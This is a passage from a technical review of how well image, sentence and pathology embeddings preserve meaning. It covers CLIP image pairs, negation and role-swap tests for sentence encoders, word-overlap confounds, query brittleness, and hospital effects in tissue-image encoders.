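Many language models that accept images use CLIP's image encoder. Tong and colleagues put their 300 questions to several of these models and counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right, so guessing would score 25%. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that uses CLIP, scored 24.7%, and an earlier LLaVA scored 5.5%. A model that can't tell the images apart should score far below chance, because it will tend to give the same answer for both. GPT-4V, one of two models that beat chance, scored 38.7%. These results are from late 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models.

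Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Even if every mistake fell in a different pair, they would have got about 91% of the pairs right.

Language models tended to do badly on the same kinds of difference as CLIP. Across the nine kinds, the correlation with CLIP's scores was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, both of which use CLIP. Tong and colleagues take this as a sign that the weaknesses pass from the encoder to the language model. But the correlations rest on only nine data points, and some kinds of difference may be harder for any system.

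A more direct test is to change the encoder. When the researchers replaced three-quarters of the CLIP features in the earlier LLaVA with DINOv2 features, its score rose from 5.5% to 18.7%, but its score for following instructions fell from 81.8 to 75.8. DINOv2 had an advantage, as MFCCs did in the 2019 music test, because the researchers chose pairs that it separates. They partly addressed this by adding features from MAE, another network trained only on images, which they had not used to choose the pairs. LLaVA-1.5 rose from 24.7% to 27.3% with MAE and to 28.0% with DINOv2. Features from both networks therefore helped, but only by four or five pairs out of 150.

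Later work has tried to improve CLIP itself. *un²CLIP* retrained several versions and raised their average scores on the nine kinds of difference. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) also raised CLIP's scores, but it did so by making CLIP's embeddings more like those of DINOv2, which has the same built-in advantage on these pairs. *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (2024) partly avoids this problem. It selected pairs with a CLIP similarity between 0.96 and 0.99 and relied on people instead of DINOv2 to decide which looked different, although some of its images came from Tong and colleagues' set.

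### Close together but not identical

Tong and colleagues argue that if CLIP gives two visibly different images similar embeddings, it must have encoded at least one of them ambiguously. Li, Koh and Du found exceptions in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*. An earlier version of their paper, *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings*, describes pairs of images in which an object is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The CLIP embeddings of the paired images had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, and CLIP did no better than chance at telling left from right. LLaVA-1.5, which uses the same image encoder, was nearly 100% accurate.

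Left and right may differ only in a small part of the vector. This difference would barely affect the distance, but a trained network could still use it. The same may be true of tempo in the timbre embeddings described earlier. LLaVA also receives hundreds of vectors for different parts of the image, which may retain details that a single vector for the whole image does not.

Other recent work also puts more of the blame on the language model:

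- In *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding* (2025), LLaVA's accuracy kept improving with training even on charts that CLIP had matched to the wrong text.
- Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, tested language models on six visual tasks. The models often performed at chance, although probes could get the right answers from the image features at every layer.
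- *Seeing but Not Believing* reports that models often attend to the right part of an image while giving a wrong answer.

So the caption objective probably let CLIP's encoder give left and right very little weight in the distance, rather than making it discard them altogether. A language model can learn to amplify the small difference, but a search by cosine similarity will still return the two images as near neighbours. Metamers may also retain small differences, since they match only approximately, but the later stages of their own networks don't turn those differences into a different label.

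Herzog and Wang (2026), in *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, dispute the theory that training on captions leaves CLIP's distances between images poorly calibrated. They argue that two images with opposite labels can have enough else in common that their embeddings should be close. They recommend finding the directions in the embedding space that matter for the task instead of trying to correct the distances.

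This objection applies to many of Tong and colleagues' pairs. Their volunteers showed that people can see the differences, but nobody asked them how similar the images were. Most people would probably call two photographs of the same dog very similar, even with the dog facing left in one and right in the other. Placing them together may be right for a photo search, but it would be a serious fault in a program that checks whether a road sign points the correct way.

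## Sentence embeddings and changes of meaning

Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, much as a small visual detail can decide what a road sign means, while a complete rewording can leave the meaning intact. Counting changed words therefore fails in the cases that matter most, and text lacks even the rough distance measures that testers use for sound and images.

The Jaccard index, a common measure of word overlap, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two together. "Take the pills before dinner" and "Take the pills after dinner" share four of six words, an overlap of 0.67. "Swallow your tablets prior to the evening meal" shares only one of twelve words with the first sentence, an overlap of 0.08, but gives the same instruction. If the size of a change means the number of words it affects, the 2019 assumption that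 larger changes should move an embedding further would wrongly require this paraphrase to move it further than the change from "before" to "after".

Because testers can't say how far apart two sentences should be, they rely on known relations of meaning. For example, a sentence should be closer to its paraphrase than to its negation.

### Sentence triplets in 2018

In *Exploring Semantic Properties of Sentence Embeddings*, Zhu, Li and de Melo (2018) built tests from groups of three sentences, each containing an original, a variant with the same meaning and a variant with a changed meaning. An encoder normally passes if the original has a higher cosine similarity to the variant with the same meaning than to the other variant. They compared two similarities because a negated sentence is still about the same subject, so its similarity to the original should be fairly high anyway.

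A program made most of the edits, and people checked the results for grammar and meaning. There were five test sets:

| Test | Sentence | Should be closer | Should be further away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation detection | A rabbit is jumping over the fence | A rabbit is hopping over the fence | A rabbit is not jumping over the fence |
| Negation variants | A girl is not cutting butter | There is no girl cutting butter | A girl is cutting butter |
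| Clause relatedness | Octel said the purchase was expected | The purchase was expected | Octel said the purchase was not expected |
| Argument sensitivity | Lilly loves Imogen | Imogen is loved by Lilly | Imogen loves Lilly |
| Fixed point reorder | A dog is running on concrete and is holding a blue ball | A sentence that people rated as equivalent | Concrete and is holding a blue ball a dog is running on |

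Of the five encoders, GloVe averaging, P-Means and Sent2Vec average vectors for words or short phrases. SkipThought processes the words of a sentence in order and was trained to predict the surrounding sentences. InferSent was trained on pairs of sentences labelled by whether one implies or contradicts the other. The table gives the percentage of triplets each encoder passed. Guessing would score 50%, or 33% on negation variants, where one similarity has to be the highest of three.

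| Test | GloVe average | P-Means | Sent2Vec | SkipThought | InferSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation detection | 13.1 | 6.8 | 42.0 | 78.2 | 91.1 |
| Negation variants | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 23.0 | 85.8 |
| Clause relatedness | 4.6 | 2.5 | 32.9 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| Argument sensitivity | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
| Fixed point reorder | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 72.9 |

The last row contains zeros because an average of word vectors doesn't depend on word order. The scrambled sentence therefore has a similarity of 100% to the original, and no paraphrase can score higher. InferSent's success with negation probably comes from its training data, where negation is common.

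Some of the expected orders are debatable. Removing "Octel said" turns a report into a plain claim, so an encoder that moves the sentence a long way isn't clearly wrong. The swapped-role test may also be harder than it looks, because in one of the paper's examples "Harley asked Abigail to bake some muffins" becomes "Abigail is asked to bake some muffins", which leaves Harley out. The pass rule for this test is also unclear. According to the text, the passive sentence should be closer to the original than to the swapped one. SkipThought meets that rule on average (83.4% against 82.3%) but scores 4.7%, so the score probably comes from the usual rule, which compares the original with each variant.

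These results are now history, since all five encoders predate the networks that current search systems use. The triplet design has lasted.

### Newer encoders on negation and swapped roles

*Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) automates the changes of meaning. It converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, edits the graph, and turns it back into a sentence, called a foil. The edits can negate a verb, swap two roles, replace a word with its antonym or a more general term, or delete a detail. A separate network then keeps only the foils it classifies, with over 90% confidence, as contradicting the original.

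They tested 29 encoders on two collections of paraphrases. The average word overlap between a paraphrase and its original is 0.90 in PAWS but only 0.40 in the other collection, which ChatGPT wrote. The table shows how often some of the encoders placed the original closer to the paraphrase than to the foil.

| Encoder | PAWS (%) | ChatGPT paraphrases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-large | 95.5 | 82.0 |
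| ember-v1 | 96.0 | 76.0 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 91.3 | 70.5 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 95.5 | 69.6 |
| LaBSE | 97.3 | 55.3 |
| Komninos, an average of word vectors | 91.4 | 32.6 |

The word average doesn't represent who did what to whom, yet it scored 91.4% on PAWS, so a high score there is weak evidence that an encoder represents meaning. On the ChatGPT paraphrases, the word average did much worse than guessing, and five other encoders also scored below 50%. LaBSE, which was trained to match translations, had the best score on PAWS but was close to guessing on the ChatGPT paraphrases.

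In Li and colleagues' ChatGPT triplets, role swaps seem to have caused the most errors relative to their number, and negations the fewest. The percentages reported for the five kinds of foil add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of all the errors. Role swaps make up 15.3% of the triplets and 20.8% of the errors, while negations make up 36.5% of the triplets and 29.2% of the errors. Li and colleagues conclude that encoders handle negation and antonyms worst, but these shares don't account for some kinds of foil being more common than others.

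*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026), a later test by some of the same researchers, fits this reading. It tests whether an encoder places a non-English sentence closer to its English translation than to an English foil. Across more than 275 languages, negation was consistently the easiest change to detect, while role swaps, antonyms and more general terms were harder. Accuracy fell by about 16% from single sentences to paragraphs, though the foil still altered only one sentence. Larger encoders built on language models did no better than smaller ones.

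The foils in both studies are imperfect controlled changes because converting a sentence to a graph and back can alter more than the intended detail. In one role swap from Michail and colleagues, a sentence about tidal forces between galaxies became one about a team "forcing the dark matter of the galaxy to darken". An encoder could give such a foil a low similarity score because it is garbled rather than because the roles were swapped. Converting the original to a graph and back without editing the graph would show how much of the change in the embedding comes from the conversion.

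Scale hasn't solved the problem with relations either. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested two large recent encoders, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B. Both were almost perfect when the foil named a different person or place, but struggled when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as which thing is the subject and which is the object.

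### Scores on standard benchmarks

Researchers usually evaluate a sentence encoder by how well its similarity scores correlate with people's similarity ratings of sentence pairs from a benchmark such as STS-B. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared this correlation with two tests of negation.

The simpler test uses STS-B pairs that people rated as nearly equivalent and checks whether a sentence is closer to its partner than to its own negation. For "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", the encoder gte-base-en-v1.5 gave a similarity of 0.82 to a paraphrase and 0.94 to the negation. In the harder test, SemAntoNeg, the encoder must pick the right paraphrase from three candidates that combine negations with antonyms, so guessing scores 33%. For "The shop is open", "The shop is not closed" would be right and "The shop is not open" wrong.

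| Encoder | Correlation with STS-B ratings (×100) | Paraphrase over negation (%) | SemAntoNeg (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 88.6 | 83.6 | 65.8 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 87.7 | 79.8 | 64.7 |
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 87.3 | 79.3 | 47.1 |
| e5-base-v2 | 86.6 | 72.6 | 54.6 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 86.4 | 71.5 | 31.3 |
| multilingual-e5 | 85.3 | 76.4 | 68.9 |

The correlations lie within about three points of each other, while the SemAntoNeg scores range from below chance to more than twice that. Multilingual-e5 has the lowest correlation in the table and the best SemAntoNeg score. Model size does not reliably predict the SemAntoNeg score either. gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct and SFR-Embedding-2_R are both built on language models with about 7 billion parameters, but the first scored 81.8% on SemAntoNeg and the second scored 58.5%.

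Broader benchmarks also don't measure much of this. MTEB combines many tasks, including retrieval, classification and clustering. Li and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.54 between their ranking of the 29 encoders and the MTEB ranking. Of these, cde-small-v1 ranked highest on MTEB but 19th on their test, and their top encoder ranked 16th on MTEB.

Poor scores on negation don't mean that an embedding lacks the information. Cao calculated how much each coordinate $k$ contributes, on average, to placing the paraphrase closer than the negation. With $\bar v_k$ for this contribution and $a$ for a constant that controls the strength of the effect, Cao multiplied each coordinate by

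$$w_k=\frac{e^{a\bar v_k}}{\sum_i e^{a\bar v_i}}$$

Weights learned from only 200 SemAntoNeg examples raised the average accuracy of eight encoders from 59% to 74% on other examples from that test. Learned channel weights had similarly improved AlexNet's distances.

### Word overlap in the encoders and in the tests

Word overlap may be the spurious feature behind these errors. Texts that share many words usually have related meanings, but overlap is misleading when changing one word alters the meaning. Contrastive training may encourage encoders to depend on it. If a batch contains a question about pills, its answer, and unrelated sentences about football and tax, an encoder can find the answer from shared words alone. Rizwan and colleagues also suggest that this kind of training exploits the easiest signal that separates the examples.

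Word overlap can also mislead the tester. People usually reverse a sentence's meaning by changing a word or two, but paraphrase it by replacing most of the words. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, points out that in a test written this way, the reversals share many words with the original sentence and the paraphrases share few. Overlap is then a confounder, and the result can't show whether an encoder ignores meaning or just gives wording more weight.

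Frias separated the two with a design that crosses meaning with overlap. For "Take the pills before dinner", the four cells could look like this, with the word overlap in brackets:

| | Many shared words | Few shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Same instruction | Take the tablets before dinner (0.67) | Swallow your tablets prior to the evening meal (0.08) |
| Different instruction | Take the pills after dinner (0.67) | Swallow your tablets once the evening meal is over (0.08) |

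The fair comparison is between cells in the same column, where an encoder that measured only overlap would score at chance. The natural test instead compares the top right cell with the bottom left, and the same encoder would get every such comparison wrong.

Frias tried nine encoder configurations on two tasks and calculated the chance that a pair with the same meaning scores higher than a pair with different meanings. With the natural comparison, this chance was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 cases and never above 0.04. With overlap held fixed, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.815, where guessing gives 0.5. When Frias compared only reversals and paraphrases that shared most of their words with the original, it was between 0.79 and 0.90 for the two strongest encoders. So some encoders that had seemed unable to detect reversed meaning could detect it reasonably well.

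This small preprint has ten pairs per cell and one person's labels, so its exact scores are uncertain. The argument about design doesn't depend on those scores and helps to interpret the other tests. The ChatGPT paraphrases share few words with the original, which puts encoders at a disadvantage, whereas the PAWS paraphrases share so many that even a word average does well. The multilingual test largely avoids this problem because a sentence in another language usually shares few words with either English candidate. This may partly explain why LaBSE was near the top there, although its training on translations must also have helped.

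The unmatched comparison still matters for predicting how a program will behave, because its users will write reversals and paraphrases as they naturally would. Frias examined a "drift guard", which checks whether a rewritten instruction still means the same as the original and raises an alarm when their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. It missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one that turned "Withhold the study drug" into "Administer the study drug", with a similarity of 0.96. Much of this failure comes from the threshold, since none of the 56 similarities was below 0.83. But even with the thresholds that worked best in hindsight, the average of the guard's accuracy on changed rewrites and its accuracy on faithful ones was only 57% on one set of rewrites and 55% on another. The similarity scores were least useful for detecting weakened obligations ("must" to "should")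 and altered quantities, rather than negation.

### Small edits to image-search queries

A change that keeps the meaning can also do harm if it changes what a search returns. Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, studied this in CLIP, whose text encoder places a written query in the same space as images. They took 190 queries from a video-search competition, ranked about a million video frames for each, edited the queries and ranked the frames again. The edits fell into three classes:

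- surface edits, such as typos, punctuation and capital letters
- reductions to nouns or keywords, sometimes in shuffled order
- rewordings with synonyms or paraphrases

To compare the original ranking $A$ with the new one $B$, they used rank-biased overlap. Let $A_k$ and $B_k$ be the top $k$ results in each. Without an extra factor of $1/k$ that appears to be a misprint, since it would give even identical rankings a score below 0.05, the measure is

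$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{k} p^{\,k-1}\,\frac{|A_k\cap B_k|}{|A_k\cup B_k|}$$

RBO gives the most weight to agreement near the top of the rankings. With the chosen $p=0.99$, it mainly reflects the first few hundred results. Instability is $1-\text{RBO}$, so 0 means the same ranking and 1 means no results in common.

Reductions and rewordings caused the most instability. Cutting a query down to nouns or keywords did more damage than shuffling the words that remained, which suggests that CLIP largely ignores word order. Surface edits changed the rankings less, but even adding a full stop to the end of a query changed them, though it shouldn't have. The most stable networks included FARE2-H14, which was trained to resist changes to individual characters, and EVA02-L14, which uses a language model as its text encoder, but EVA02-L14 did poorly on reduced queries.

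An edit that moves the query's embedding a long way should be expected to change the ranking. To find changes out of proportion to the movement, Tran and Rossetto defined brittleness as

$$\mathcal B=\log\left(\frac{\text{instability}\times \bar d}{d}\right)$$

where $d$ is the cosine distance between the original and edited query and $\bar d$ is the average distance between different queries. Dividing by $d$ corrects for the size of the movement, and multiplying by $\bar d$ allows for encoders that spread all their queries more widely. Suppose $\bar d$ is 0.5. A full stop that moves a query by 0.01 and causes an instability of 0.2 has a brittleness of $\log 10\approx 2.3$. A paraphrase that moves it by 0.2 and causes an instability of 0.6 has a brittleness of $\log 1.5\approx 0.4$, although it changed the ranking three times as much.

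Surface edits were the worst by this measure. Tran and Rossetto take this to mean that CLIP overreacts to trivial changes, but the formula may inflate their scores. For small angles, cosine distance grows with the square of the angle. Turning a query by 2 degrees gives a distance of about 0.0006, and turning it by 20 degrees gives about 0.06, a hundred times as much. If instability grew in proportion to the angle, the smaller turn would have ten times the ratio of instability to distance, and so a brittleness 2.3 higher, without any overreaction. Dividing instability by the angle instead of the distance would be a fairer test.

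High instability isn't always a fault. Cutting "a man in a red coat" to "man coat" removes the colour, so the results should change. When a collection contains hundreds of suitable frames, two rankings can differ greatly even though both are useful. Counting the relevant frames in each ranking would show whether the edits made the search worse.

### Relatedness and equivalence

For many searches, an encoder doesn't need to separate a statement from its negation. Someone who searches for "coffee causes cancer" probably wants an article titled "Coffee does not cause cancer", which answers the question better than a paraphrase of the claim would. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) makes the general point that the similarity an encoder learns depends on its training, so no single encoder suits every use.

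People's ratings partly reflect relatedness too. The STS-B scale gives some credit for sharing a topic, and its description doesn't mention negation. Cao found that encoders assign a sentence and its negation about the same similarity as pairs that people scored between 0.6 and 0.8 out of 1. The study didn't collect human ratings of the negated pairs, so it doesn't establish whether that similarity is too high.

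Triplet tests are less vulnerable to this objection than tests of a single similarity, because they allow the negation to be close as long as the paraphrase is closer. A search engine that shows ten results doesn't need even this order, since the reader can tell which results agree with the query. The order is necessary when a program acts on a match without a person checking it. For example, a customer-service program that reuses stored answers could treat "Can I cancel after 30 days?" and "Can I cancel before 30 days?" as the same question and give the wrong reply.

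Adjusting an encoder for such uses weakens its agreement with people's ratings, though the loss can be small. When Cao learned weights from STS-B negations, the encoders chose the paraphrase over the negation in 81.9% of cases, up from 77.3%, but their correlation with people's ratings fell by about one point. Cao therefore suggests applying the weights only to tasks where negation matters. Another option is to find candidates by embedding distance and then have a second network read both texts together to check whether they agree. Frias tried such a network as a replacement for the drift guard. It gave a faithful rewrite a better score than a changed one in 83% of comparisons on one set of rewrites, but in only 53%, close to guessing, on a set written separately.

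## Tissue-image embeddings that group by hospital

Most of the tests so far use changes that researchers made on purpose, but tissue images vary in a similar way without anyone intending it. To examine a possible cancer, a laboratory cuts a thin slice of tissue, stains it so that the cells stand out, and scans the glass slide. Staining fluids, procedures and scanners differ between hospitals, so slides of similar tumours can look quite different. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) shows examples from Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node slides from Dutch hospitals, where one centre's images are markedly more purple than another's.

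Such differences are a naturally occurring transformation that should not change the diagnosis, because the colour of the stain doesn't affect whether a tumour is malignant. But an encoder trained without labels learns whatever recurs in its images, including the look of each laboratory's slides. If one hospital supplies mostly malignant slides and another mostly benign ones, the hospital becomes a confounder.

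The within-space test requires an original and a changed copy of the same input, but different hospitals rarely stain and scan the same piece of tissue. Researchers have therefore mostly counted how many of each image's neighbours share its diagnosis and how many come from the same hospital.

### Neighbours from the same centre

De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten pathology foundation models, which are encoders trained on large collections of slides to serve many tasks. The test images came from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection, and covered breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach cancers from five medical centres. Not every centre had every cancer, which left 20 combinations of cancer and centre. For each combination, the researchers took 10 slides and cut 10 small patches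 from each slide, for 2,000 patches in total.

They then found each patch's 50 nearest neighbours by cosine distance. The robustness index divides the number of neighbours with the same cancer type by the number from the same centre, after adding up both counts over all the patches:

$$R_k=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}(y_j=y_i)}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}(c_j=c_i)}$$

Here $k$ is 50, $y$ is the cancer type, $c$ is the centre, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The researchers also trained linear probes to predict the centre and the cancer type.

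| Encoder | Robustness index | Accuracy on centre | Accuracy on cancer type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.74 | 0.993 | 0.830 |
| Phikon | 0.84 | 0.987 | 0.829 |
| UNI | 0.88 | 0.956 | 0.713 |
| UNI2-h | 0.93 | 0.960 | 0.754 |
| Virchow | 0.93 | 0.932 | 0.727 |
| Virchow2 | 1.2 | 0.957 | 0.786 |

(The accuracies for Virchow and Virchow2 are for a shorter version of their embeddings.)

Virchow2 was the only one of the ten encoders with an index above 1, meaning that neighbouring embeddings shared a cancer type more often than they shared a medical centre. But a probe could identify the centre from Virchow2's embeddings about as well as from UNI2-h's. The two encoders differ mainly in how much the centre affects the distances between embeddings.

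The index doesn't measure how good an encoder is overall. In this dataset, two random patches share a cancer type 21% of the time and a centre equally often, so an encoder that placed patches at random would score about 1 and match or beat nine of the ten encoders. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74 even though it had the highest accuracy on cancer type in the table.

Encoders that were better at predicting the cancer type also tended to be better at predicting the centre. De Jong and colleagues therefore ask whether the accuracy on cancer type depends on features of the centre. In this dataset, the centre alone can't explain much of that accuracy, because someone who knew only the centre of each patch could name the right cancer at most 25% of the time, no better than always answering "breast". Perhaps the two accuracies rise together because some encoders preserve more detail of every kind. The worry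 is more serious for collections in which particular cancers come mostly from particular hospitals.

De Jong and colleagues tested this more directly by examining the wrong-class neighbours that mislead a nearest-neighbour classifier. They call these neighbours same-centre confounders when they come from the same centre as the patch being classified. They measured how common these confounders are using only breast and colon cancer, the two types with slides from all five centres. If an encoder ignored the centre, a fifth of the misleading neighbours would come from the patch's own centre. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours did.

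This is good evidence that the centre contributes to the errors, at least for classifiers based on distance. The evidence for linear probes is weaker. A linear probe was also more likely to misclassify the patches that nearest-neighbour classifiers often got wrong because of the centre, but some patches may just be hard to classify by any method.

### The revised index in PathoROB

The first index has a flaw, because neighbours that share both the class and the centre count on both sides of the ratio. They pull it towards 1 without showing which of the two brought them close. PathoROB, a public benchmark by Kömen and colleagues, uses a revised index that leaves them out:

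$$RI=\frac{SO}{SO+OS}$$

$SO$ is the number of neighbours with the same class from other centres, and $OS$ is the number with other classes from the same centre. Take one patch with ten neighbours:

| Neighbours | Number | First index | Revised index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same class and same centre | 4 | Above and below the line | Left out |
| Same class only | 2 | Above the line | $SO$ |
| Same centre only | 4 | Below the line | $OS$ |

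The first index is $(4+2)/(4+4)=0.75$, and the revised index is $2/(2+4)\approx 0.33$. They differ partly because an even balance is 1 on the first index and 0.5 on the revised one. The first index also depends on how many neighbours share both. Removing all four would lower it to 0.5, while increasing them to 44 would raise it to 0.96, close to an even balance. The revised index would stay at 0.33 in both cases.

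PathoROB also excludes neighbours from the patch's own slide. Without this rule, an encoder could collect many matches just by recognising the slide.

Random placement doesn't always give an even balance on the revised index. Tolkach-ESCA, one of PathoROB's datasets, has six classes of oesophageal tissue from three centres, with 500 patches for each combination. Each patch has 1,000 possible neighbours that share only its class and 2,500 that share only its centre, so random placement would give an index of about 0.29. On Camelyon, which has two classes and two centres, it would give 0.5.

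The index can also vary greatly between datasets for the same encoder. For Phikon-v2, Grisi and colleagues report 0.02 on Camelyon, 0.55 on a set of TCGA slides and 0.74 on Tolkach-ESCA. Studies often average over PathoROB's datasets, which hides this variation. On Camelyon, the centre almost completely determines Phikon-v2's neighbours, yet the encoder's average of about 0.47 could be read as an almost even balance.

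### A margin for every patch

Grisi and colleagues object to how PathoROB chooses the number of neighbours. For each encoder, PathoROB finds the number at which a nearest-neighbour classifier predicts the class most accurately, then uses the median of these numbers for all encoders. On Camelyon the median is 11, but 86% to 93% of the neighbours within that range share both the class and the centre, so the index excludes them. The first neighbour that shares only one of the two typically comes at about rank 149, out of 20,400 patches.

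As a result, only 10% to 46% of the patches contribute to an encoder's score on Camelyon, and these patches differ between encoders. An encoder might look robust because the patches it would do badly on have no informative neighbours among the nearest 11. On the other two datasets, PathoROB's rule gives 61 and 71 neighbours, and most patches contribute.

Their alternative, CRoMa, gives every patch a score. For each patch, it finds the five nearest patches that share only its class, however far away they are, and takes their average distance, $d_{SO}$. It does the same for the five nearest that share only its centre, which gives $d_{OS}$. The margin is

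$$\frac{d_{OS}-d_{SO}}{d_{OS}+d_{SO}}$$

The margin is positive if patches of the same class from other centres are closer. For example, with $d_{SO}=0.2$ and $d_{OS}=0.3$, the margin is 0.2. Multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the margin unchanged, so an encoder can't increase it just by spreading its embeddings out.

Grisi and colleagues tested 20 pathology encoders and DINOv2-B, a network trained on ordinary photographs. The table shows some results on Camelyon, where the classes are tumour and normal tissue. The accuracies are for nearest-neighbour classifiers.

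| Encoder | Accuracy on class | Accuracy on centre | Revised index | Median margin | Margin of 0 or less (% of patches) | Patches in the index (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.988 | 0.957 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 12.9 | 31.4 |
| CONCH | 0.971 | 0.954 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 22.5 | 35.9 |
| UNI2-h | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 37.0 | 13.0 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.954 | 0.999 | 0.02 | −0.21 | 93.2 | 16.9 |
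| Hibou-L | 0.971 | 1.000 | 0.01 | −0.44 | 99.3 | 12.1 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.919 | 0.912 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 34.5 | 68.0 |

CONCH and Hibou-L separate tumour from normal tissue equally well, but their margins are at opposite ends of the range. Hibou-L can classify well because a patch's closest neighbours usually share both its class and its hospital. Someone using it to find similar tumours from other hospitals would first get normal tissue from the same hospital.

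DINOv2-B had a higher median margin than 11 of the 20 pathology encoders. Training on tissue images can therefore make an encoder much better at recognising tumours without making its distances depend less on the centre.

The margin adds little to the index for ranking encoders. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 on Camelyon, even though the index was missing some patches, and at least 0.93 on the other datasets. Ranking the encoders on Camelyon by how accurately nearest neighbours predicted the centre nearly reversed the margin's order (correlation of −0.94).

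The margin is more useful for finding the patches on which an encoder does badly. On all three datasets, the worst tenth of patches had a negative average margin with every encoder. If these patches came mostly from one hospital or one rare tumour type, a good median would be misleading. Grisi and colleagues suggest checking for this but haven't yet done so.

### Simulated changes give a different ranking

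Another way to test for sensitivity to stains and scanners is to imitate their effects on a single image. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) did this in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* with REET, a toolbox that some of them helped develop in 2022. They applied eleven kinds of change, including noise, compression, altered stains, blur and rotation, to patches from four datasets. For twelve pathology encoders and two older image networks, they measured how well a linear probe still separated the classes.

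For each patch and each limit on the size of the change, REET searches for the version of the change that does the most damage, so it measures performance close to the worst case, as Sturm's search over tempo changes does. The score is the area under the ROC curve, averaged over the range of limits, with 0.5 equal to guessing. Noise, brightness and compression did the most harm, with scores of about 0.4 to 0.6. Changes to stain and colour gave scores of about 0.6 to 0.75, and blur, rotation, cropping and zooming gave about 0.8 to 1.

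Phikon-v2 was among the most robust encoders in this test, together with EXAONEPath, Virchow2 and UNI2, although it ranks near the bottom on the robustness index. Both results can be right, because Yajnik and colleagues didn't measure distances between embeddings, and stain can change these without changing a linear probe's predictions. Simulated stains may also miss some of what identifies a hospital, such as how its laboratory cuts and preserves tissue, so neither test can replace the other.

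Encoder size correlated only weakly with robustness on all four datasets, and encoders with more than a billion parameters did no better than those with about 300 to 700 million. Yajnik and colleagues conclude that varied training data and good design matter more than size, but the encoders differed in many ways, so this comparison can't establish what made some more robust.

### Teaching encoders to match the same tissue

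The PLISM dataset contains images of the same tissue under many conditions, which hospital collections lack. Its makers took tissue of 46 types, stained neighbouring slices in 13 ways and scanned each on seven scanners, which gives 91 slides. Other researchers aligned these slides, so each of 16,278 positions has a matching patch on every slide. A tester can take a patch from one scanner and check whether the patch with the nearest embedding from another scanner shows the same spot. This resembles the within-space test from the 2019 music study, but here real equipment makes the change.

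Developers can use a public benchmark to choose an encoder, but two studies from 2026 used matched tissue or similar data to improve the encoders themselves. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) retrained ten encoders to respond less to differences in stain and scanner. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) presents a method called SPECTRA and applies it to seven encoders. It also notes that, as of September 2026, Filiot and colleagues' preprint didn't describe their training method, so others couldn't reproduce it.

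SPECTRA uses contrastive training. Each step uses patches from the same 900 positions under two conditions, such as two scanners. Given a patch from the first scanner, the network has to find the patch from the same position among all 900 from the second. Because every candidate comes from the second scanner, the network has to use the tissue to find the match. The method trains a small set of added weights, less than 5% of the network's size, and keeps the original weights fixed.

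Both methods raised PathoROB's index for every encoder. The table shows the averages over three datasets for the encoders that appear in both studies.

| Encoder | Original | Filiot and colleagues | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| UNI2-h | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Virchow2 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

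Filiot and colleagues raised the mean over all ten encoders from 0.72 to 0.87. SPECTRA's reported gains are somewhat inflated because its developers used the same index to decide when to stop training, as they acknowledge.

Matching the same tissue across scanners is a more direct test. The SPECTRA study kept two scanners and three stains out of training, then measured how often the nearest of 256 patches was the correct match. Training raised the success rate across scanners from 75–98%, depending on the encoder, to more than 99% for every encoder. Across stains, the rate rose from 56–83% to 88–93%. Matching across stains is harder partly because the stained samples are neighbouring slices, which don't contain exactly the same cells. The test used tissue positions that also appeared in training, so it shows that the encoders can handle new scanners and stains but not that they can match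 new tissue.

Filiot and colleagues used SCORPION, a separate dataset of 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five scanners. They made the task difficult by including patches right next to the correct one. Retraining H-Optimus-0 raised its mean average precision from 0.91 to 0.99, where 1 means the right matches always come first. Before retraining, the network matched patches well only in its last few layers. Afterwards, it matched them equally well about eight layers earlier.

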